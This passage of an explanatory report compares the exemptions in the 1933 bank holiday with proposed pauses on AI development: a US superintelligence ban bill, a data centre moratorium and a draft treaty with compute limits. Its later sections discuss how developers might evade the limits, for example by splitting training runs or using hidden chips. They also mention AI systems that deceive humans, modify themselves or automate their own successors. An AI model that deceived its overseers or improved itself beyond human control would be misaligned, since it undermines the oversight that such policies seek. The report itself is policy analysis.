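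Between 4 and 15 March, gold in circulation fell by $370 million, while other currency rose by $154 million. Part of that rise came from people and banks exchanging gold for notes. The rest could have paid for wages and food or ended up in hoards. Even if hoarders had taken all $154 million, that would have been less than half the $352 million increase in currency other than gold on 3 March.

The circulation total would not show any leakage through banks paying customers from their own vaults, because those notes were already outside the Reserve Banks. According to weekly Federal Reserve Board figures, the cash in the vaults of member banks in 90 leading cities rose from $351 million on 1 March to $559 million on 8 March, then fell to $481 million on 15 March. Some of that $78 million may have gone on payrolls, and some may have been gold or spare notes that the banks sent to the Reserve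 Banks. The figures do not cover banks in small towns, where a few thousand dollars in the vault might have been all the cash available.

All these figures are also net, so some people could have hoarded cash under the exemptions while others were bringing it back. If a frightened depositor withdrew $20 that he claimed to need for food and hoarded it, and a grocer deposited $20 of old takings in a special account, the two would cancel out. The figures do rule out leakage on anything like the scale of the run.

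Banks seem to have met the demand for exempted payments without much extra borrowing. The Reserve Banks' loans fell from $1,432 million on 4 March to $1,414 million on 8 March. Member banks' reserve balances fell by $128 million over the same four days, so the banks probably paid for new notes by drawing on those balances.

### The new notes hardly circulated

The Federal Reserve bank notes that replaced the plan for clearing-house certificates made up very little of this currency. A *New York Times* headline of 15 March, which Silber quotes, put the new currency at $2 billion and reported that the first delivery came within 24 hours of the order. The $2 billion was presumably the planned issue, since printers could hardly have finished that much in a few days.

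By 31 March the Reserve Banks had received $21 million of the notes and put $14.6 million into circulation. By the end of April they had received $67.4 million and issued $47.8 million, or about 2 percent of the amount in the headline. Employers can have paid very few wages with the notes during the closure.

The Reserve Banks also made little use of their power to issue the notes against business loans. On 31 March, government securities made up more than four-fifths of the assets pledged for the notes, while loans and other commercial paper came to $5.3 million. This total rose to $40.8 million by the end of April, when the emergency in most towns had passed.

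### The cash that came back

Between 4 March and 10 May, $1,595 million of currency returned to the Reserve Banks and the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Board calculated that banks had sent back nearly all the currency they had drawn since 1 February to fill their vaults. Of the currency paid out to the public between 1 February and 4 March, about $250 million was still outstanding. The Board reported in July that hoarded cash had continued to return in June, in larger amounts than the extra cash employers and shops needed as business recovered.

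The bank holiday had largely reversed the run of February and March 1933, but not the hoarding of the previous two years. In early May there was still about $1.2 billion more currency in circulation than two years before, although business was much worse. Most of that increase dated from 1931.

Nearly half of the returned currency, $770 million, was gold. People had withdrawn only about $300 million of gold during the run, so the returns must have included gold they had held for longer. The government had put much more pressure on them to return gold than notes. Dighe says that gold began flowing back to the banks after the Federal Reserve threatened to publish the names of people who had withdrawn it, and that people rushed to return it after Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act.

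New York's gold reserves jumped from $417 million on 7 March to $698 million on 8 March, the day of the threat. Most of this early gain probably came from the $210 million New York had borrowed from other Reserve Banks. Hoarders can't have supplied all of it, because gold in circulation across the whole country fell by only $43 million between 4 and 8 March.

The return of so much cash does not show that bankers had enforced the ban on hoarding well. Economists disagree about why people brought their money back. Silber credits what amounted to a government guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks, Dighe thinks the official review of the banks mattered too, and Wigmore stresses the controls on gold and the later devaluation. All three explain why people stopped wanting to hoard, and none of their explanations depends on bankers having spotted false requests for wages on 8 March. Also, no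 one could tell whether a note deposited in April had been withdrawn during the February run or under an exemption.

### Missing figures for wages and penalties

The Federal Reserve Board's published accounts of the emergency include no total for payments under Regulation 6, on food shipments, or Regulation 10, on wages and necessities. Woodin let banks use both regulations without reporting these payments. Only a member bank that wanted currency or credit from a Reserve Bank had to explain its needs, so a bank with enough notes in its vault could pay a whole town's wages without reporting it.

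The Reserve Banks' accounts give some idea of how much people used two smaller exemptions. At the end of March, the Reserve Banks held $81.6 million in "special deposits" for banks, a category that had not existed a month earlier. This money almost certainly came from the special trust accounts. These deposits grew to $98.6 million by the end of April. The full total was probably higher, because these figures leave out any special deposits that banks did not place with a Reserve Bank.

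Payroll loans to employers seem to have been much less important. The Reserve Banks most likely recorded them with their loans to nonmember banks, and that whole category came to only $1.4 million on 31 March, up from $0.8 million at the end of February, before the payroll loans existed. Employers who borrowed for a single payday on 11 March could have repaid their loans by the end of the month, so the March figure does not measure total payroll lending, but it does suggest that few employers still depended on these loans once most banks had reopened.

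The Federal Reserve Board printed the penalties in full, but its accounts of the emergency also do not mention any bank or banker being punished for misusing an exemption. Prosecutions could have come later, and would appear in court records rather than monthly statistics. Even if there were none, that could mean that bankers obeyed the rules, that they refused doubtful requests to be safe, or that nobody checked.

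Dighe describes how a small group at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve spent the week drafting a law and then deciding which of several thousand banks could reopen. They had little time to examine individual withdrawals for wages as well, and are unlikely to have done so. If a record of those withdrawals survives, it is most likely in the files of the twelve Reserve Banks, where member banks' requests for currency should state how much they wanted and why.

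## How exemptions can weaken a halt, and what follows for an AI pause

Nobody can say how much of the money banks paid out under the wage exemption went to hoarders. A simple model can still show how much damage false claims could do, and which safeguards limit it best. The same reasoning is relevant to proposals to pause the development of advanced AI, most of which would let some AI work continue.

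### How long a bank's cash lasts

Suppose a bank holds cash C and cannot get more. Its customers need E a day for wages, food and other essentials, and hoarders try to withdraw H a day. The bank tries to pay only for essentials, but it accepts a share m of the hoarders' requests as essential. The cash then lasts C / (E + mH) days.

Let C be $100,000, E $5,000 and H $40,000. (These figures are purely illustrative and do not describe any bank in 1933.)

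| Case | Cash paid out per day | Days the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The bank catches every false request (m = 0) | $5,000 | 20 |
| One-tenth of hoarders' requests pass (m = 0.1) | $9,000 | 11.1 |
| One-quarter pass (m = 0.25) | $15,000 | 6.7 |
| One-quarter pass, and the bank refuses a fifth of genuine requests | $14,000 | 7.1 |
| One-quarter pass, but hoarders want only $10,000 a day | $7,500 | 13.3 |
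| The bank pays everyone (m = 1) | $45,000 | 2.2 |

Even if a banker catches three in four false requests, his cash runs out in a third of the time it would if he paid only genuine ones, because hoarders want eight times as much as people in need. If he also turns away a fifth of the genuine requests, his cash lasts less than half a day longer. Stricter screening helps only if it mostly rejects false requests.

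Calming the hoarders works better. If they want $10,000 a day instead of $40,000, the cash lasts twice as long even though the banker is no better at spotting them. This makes the 1933 currency figures hard to interpret. They show that total leakage, mH, was small compared with the run, but that may be because bankers caught most false requests or because few people made any.

The model understates how much a long-lasting exemption would weaken the halt, because it holds m and H fixed. Over time, customers would learn which reasons bankers accepted, and more depositors would ask out of fear if they saw their bank running short.

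### What each safeguard changes

A purpose test lowers m more when the banker can check the claim. A banker in 1933 could compare a mill's payroll with the previous month's, but he had no similar record of what a family spent on food. False claims for food were therefore harder to catch, though also smaller.

Rationing instead limits the total paid out. If the bank in the example pays out at most $8,000 a day, its cash lasts at least 12.5 days whatever the hoarders do. But with m at 0.25, it faces $15,000 of plausible requests a day. If it pays everyone the same fraction, people with genuine needs get about $2,700 of their $5,000, and hoarders get about $5,300. Rationing therefore protects the bank better than it protects the mill's workers. The Reserve Banks partly avoided this problem by making a bank explain its needs before they sent it notes.

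Personal liability also lowers m. But bankers in 1933 risked punishment only for paying, so liability encouraged them to refuse genuine requests too, which saves little cash and does the most harm. Sworn statements put the risk on customers, who know what the money is for, and should deter some of them from asking.

The special accounts for new deposits brought cash back into the banks. Here C must be the cash of the whole banking system, because a bank could not use these deposits to meet its own old obligations. If shopkeepers deposit $3,000 of every $5,000 paid out for essentials, the system loses only $2,000 a day through those payments. Its cash then lasts 50 days instead of 20 if there is no leakage, but only 8.3 days instead of 6.7 if m is 0.25. Money that hoarders take does not come back through the shops, so the accounts help most where the other safeguards are already working.

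An expiry date limits how long leakage can add up. Treasury Secretary Woodin's wage exemption ran for 12 days, from 7 to 18 March. The bank in the example could last that long only if m stayed below about 8 percent. An expiry date also requires officials to decide whether the exemption is still needed, which they might otherwise put off.

### What the AI proposals would let continue

Companies train a modern AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The amount of arithmetic used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and many proposals use it to decide what to stop.

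In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

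In March, Sanders had introduced a narrower bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would stop companies from building or upgrading the data centres that house AI chips.

The most detailed international plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would start with the United States and China and aim to cover the world.

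The comparison with 1933, in this table and below, is this report's own inference from the two sets of rules, not a claim taken from the AI proposals or their critics.

| Halt | What may continue | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, under the wage exemption | Payments for wages and necessities | Each bank, under the Treasury's rules | The exemption ended on 18 March 1933 |
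| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on systems below 10²⁵ operations that have no listed dangerous trait | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set rules; the ban is permanent |
| Data centre moratorium | Use of existing data centres | Congress | When a new law expressly ends it |
| Draft treaty | Running existing models, small training runs, larger ones with approval, and carve-outs for particular purposes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | No fixed date |

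The moratorium has the simplest exemption, but existing data centres can train new models as well as run old ones. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without stopping anyone from using today's chips to build a more capable system.

### A ban on what a system can do

Casar said that his and Sanders's bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The limit of 10²⁵ operations fits that aim because it leaves smaller models alone. But the sponsors' one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), lists no exemptions for particular purposes or users, such as hospitals or safety researchers.

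The bill also has a much stricter test, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

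The bill's sponsors had themselves announced that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have, which is hard to dispute given the quoted wording. The word "possess" matters most, because a company could stop all training and still break the law by keeping the model it had.

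Unlike Woodin's wage exemption, which depended on what the money was for, this test depends on what a system can do, so nobody can get a banned model approved by giving a false purpose. But the test also rules out every legitimate use of a banned model. A hospital that used a general-purpose model to summarise patient records would lose it if it could also automate AI research.

Somebody would have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means, and the bill's timing makes that difficult. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Unless Congress gave the job to an existing agency in the meantime, a hospital or laboratory with an urgent question would have nobody to ask. In 1933, Woodin was already in office, and the twelve Reserve Banks could take questions from the first week. The lesson from 1933 is to have an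 office that can grant exemptions on the day the halt begins.

The end of the pause depends on the regulator, not on whether AI is safe. Congress could prolong the pause by failing to fund the department, or the department could end it quickly with weak rules. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, a little like the banks that needed a licence to reopen in 1933.

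The penalties would probably encourage refusals, as penalties did in 1933. They reach 20 years in prison in some cases and, according to Reason, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer unsure whether a system has a forbidden trait would have good reason to drop the work, even if a court would later have allowed it.

The sponsors narrowed one definition before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the later text, as Stan describes it, a system has to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. The narrower definition makes little difference if the list of traits covers the same systems.

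### Limits on training and carve-outs by purpose

Scher and his co-authors would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model could do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They therefore set limits by computing power:

- Anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² operations without approval. That is about a week's work for 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.
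- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance reporting and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers would hand over their code and give supervised access to their data, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would any further training of an existing model above 10²³.

Existing models could keep running, partly because between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download.

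A developer might try to split one large training run into many small ones, much as a hoarder might make several small withdrawals. The draft would therefore also require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At the rate above, a run of 10²⁴ operations on the largest unmonitored group would take almost two years.

The carve-outs by purpose look weaker. The technical body could authorise them for medicine, driverless cars, AI safety tests and anything else its Director-General considered safe. They could even allow training above 10²⁴. This open-ended wording resembles the "other similar essential purposes" in the wage exemption, which Woodin stretched to cover cotton. A declared purpose also does not limit what a large model can do. A company could train a general-purpose model, use it in medicine, and find that it was also good at designing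 AI.

Inspectors with access to the code and data could catch some of this. The American and Chinese vetoes also help, since each government has reason to block the other's doubtful projects, although they could also agree to approve each other's. The carve-outs have no end date, whereas emergency changes to the computing limits lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them. Under a similar rule for carve-outs, the technical body would have to justify each one again, with evidence of what the permitted work had produced.

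Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, only four of which specify an amount of computing. Those four ban runs outright starting at thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be banned under two of the plans and subject to licensing or monitoring under the other two.

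An exemption can also depend on who the user is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chip controls that would let only authorised operators run very large clusters. Authorisation is easy to check before granting access, but an authorised company could then use the cluster for anything unless someone also inspects the work.

Any fixed limit on computing weakens over time. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ today, and after about four years, one that takes 10²⁶. This could happen without anyone breaking the limit, which is why the draft also restricts research into training methods.

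### Chips and staff that serve both purposes

Running old models can be hard to tell apart from training new ones because the same chips can do both. An electricity bill or satellite image may show that a data centre is busy without showing what it is doing. Banks in 1933 had the same problem distinguishing a mill cashier who needed cash for wages from a frightened depositor who wanted to hoard it.

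Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts are ordinary inference. A company could also save the answers its model gives to paying customers and use them later to train another model.

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions of these controls need another two to five years of development. Until then, an exemption for existing models depends on inspectors being able to enter the buildings and understand what they find.

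Separating the staff is harder still. A company that keeps a model running needs engineers to fix faults, block misuse and reduce costs. If one of them finds a way to run the model on half as many chips, customers pay less, but developers can also run twice as many reinforcement learning attempts. The treaty's drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and rely partly on whistleblowers. Interviews may reveal a secret project, but they are less useful for deciding whether a permitted improvement also helps with forbidden work.

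Models that can do AI research themselves pose the greatest difficulty. The draft mainly controls training, but it says that a halt must also control inference once a model can substantially automate AI development. Models are much closer to that point now than they were when the draft was written in 2025. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

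In the bank model, essential payments and leakage were separate, and only m connected them. With an AI model that can do research, each permitted use could be a source of leakage. A pharmaceutical company and an AI laboratory could rent the same model from the same data centre and differ only in the questions they asked it.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. This bill could in principle stop the laboratory without restricting the pharmaceutical company. But it would bring back the purpose test, and somebody would have to check what users do with the model, so it might be narrower in law than the September bill but harder to enforce. It would first need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and never defines, according to Reason.

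### Should an AI pause have exemptions?

Exemptions could make an AI pause ineffective even if most of them worked as intended, because one failure might be enough. In 1933, the money that leaked out to hoarders mattered only in total. A bank could lose a few thousand dollars this way and carry on, and the notes might come back in April. The draft treaty is motivated by the fear of even one superintelligent system, which nobody may be able to recall.

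Suppose the technical body approves 50 large training runs for medicine and safety research, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If the chance per run is 0.1 percent, the overall chance is about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true figure. But if the drafters are right about the danger, a leakage rate that would have pleased bankers in 1933 could be far too high for an AI pause.

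The case for exemptions is that people would not tolerate a pause without them. Many businesses and public services now depend on AI models. Switching everything off would harm people who have nothing to do with building superintelligence, and would give them reason to break the rules or vote out the government. The treaty's drafters accept part of this argument and let existing chips keep running, as a compromise between safety and political support. They acknowledge that if countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to intervene.

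The bank holiday supports the case for exemptions, though workarounds would be a greater threat to an AI pause. When people could not use banks, they turned to scrip and shop credit, which did not drain the banks' cash or gold, so the halt kept working. Developers shut out of monitored data centres might move abroad, train on hidden chips or modify models they had already downloaded, which would continue the activity the pause was meant to stop. Letting people use existing models under supervision may therefore strengthen a pause, if it reduces demand for unsupervised ones.

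Some people reject a pause altogether. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that earlier technologies raised similar fears but made workers more productive and created better-paid jobs. It adds that AI's potential is no reason for a moratorium, especially while China is not slowing down. If a pause is unnecessary, there is no need to debate its exemptions, and the losses it causes bring no benefit.

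The historical argument is stronger on jobs than on loss of control, because earlier machines could not take over designing their successors. The point about China is a good objection to the United States pausing alone. The treaty's drafters make a similar point, estimating that the United States would gain only about six months by doing so before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The objection is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, though China would have to sign it and someone would have to check that China complied.

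Some critics take a middle position. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a response to the first announcement, the AI researcher Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's supporters included employees of leading AI companies, but he gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

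The safest exemption seems to be one that lets particular existing models keep running, under monitoring and with their parameters unchanged. Inspectors can compare a model's parameters with a recorded copy, which is easier than judging what someone intends to do with the model. But this exemption is safe only for models that cannot do much AI research. For the most capable models, officials would also have to restrict uses, or else switch the models off and do without them.

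### Where the comparison with 1933 breaks down

The bank holiday was short. The first banks reopened after a week, and customers of the others could hope for a decision soon. Rough rules and occasional unfairness are easier to bear for a week, and people have less time to learn how to get round the rules. Scher and his co-authors want a halt on AI that could last for decades, so it would need an appeals process and regular revision of its limits, which Woodin could mostly do without.

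Roosevelt also closed an industry that the government already supervised. Examiners knew the banks, the banks kept books, and a bank that ran out of notes had to ask a Reserve Bank or a correspondent for more. No government has a comparable record of AI chips. The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find and register their larger chip clusters. The paper proposing the treaty says intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but finding smaller ones would depend on sales records, interviews and domestic police work.

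Bankers in 1933 knew that to reopen normally they had to prove, roughly, that their bank was sound. Officials could make mistakes, but they had accounts to examine and long experience of doing so. The treaty's drafters suggest several conditions for ending an AI halt. One is a research field with years of success in making AI systems act as people intend, and another is established agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. Experts could dispute for years whether either had been met. Governments might also add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

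The demand for forbidden activity would probably also move in the opposite direction during an AI pause. Once depositors trusted the reopened banks, they had little reason to hoard, so H fell and the remaining controls mattered less. A long pause could instead make cheating more attractive, because better chips and methods would make a secret project cheaper, and the first country to succeed would gain more while its rivals kept to the pause.

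Most American banks were already shut or restricted when Roosevelt signed his order, so the national closure stopped less business than its wording suggests, and a bank that obeyed it did not face competitors that carried on as normal. AI companies, by contrast, would be stopping in the middle of a race. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. A government that believes this will see every exemption its rival requests, even one for medical research, as a possible way to get ahead.
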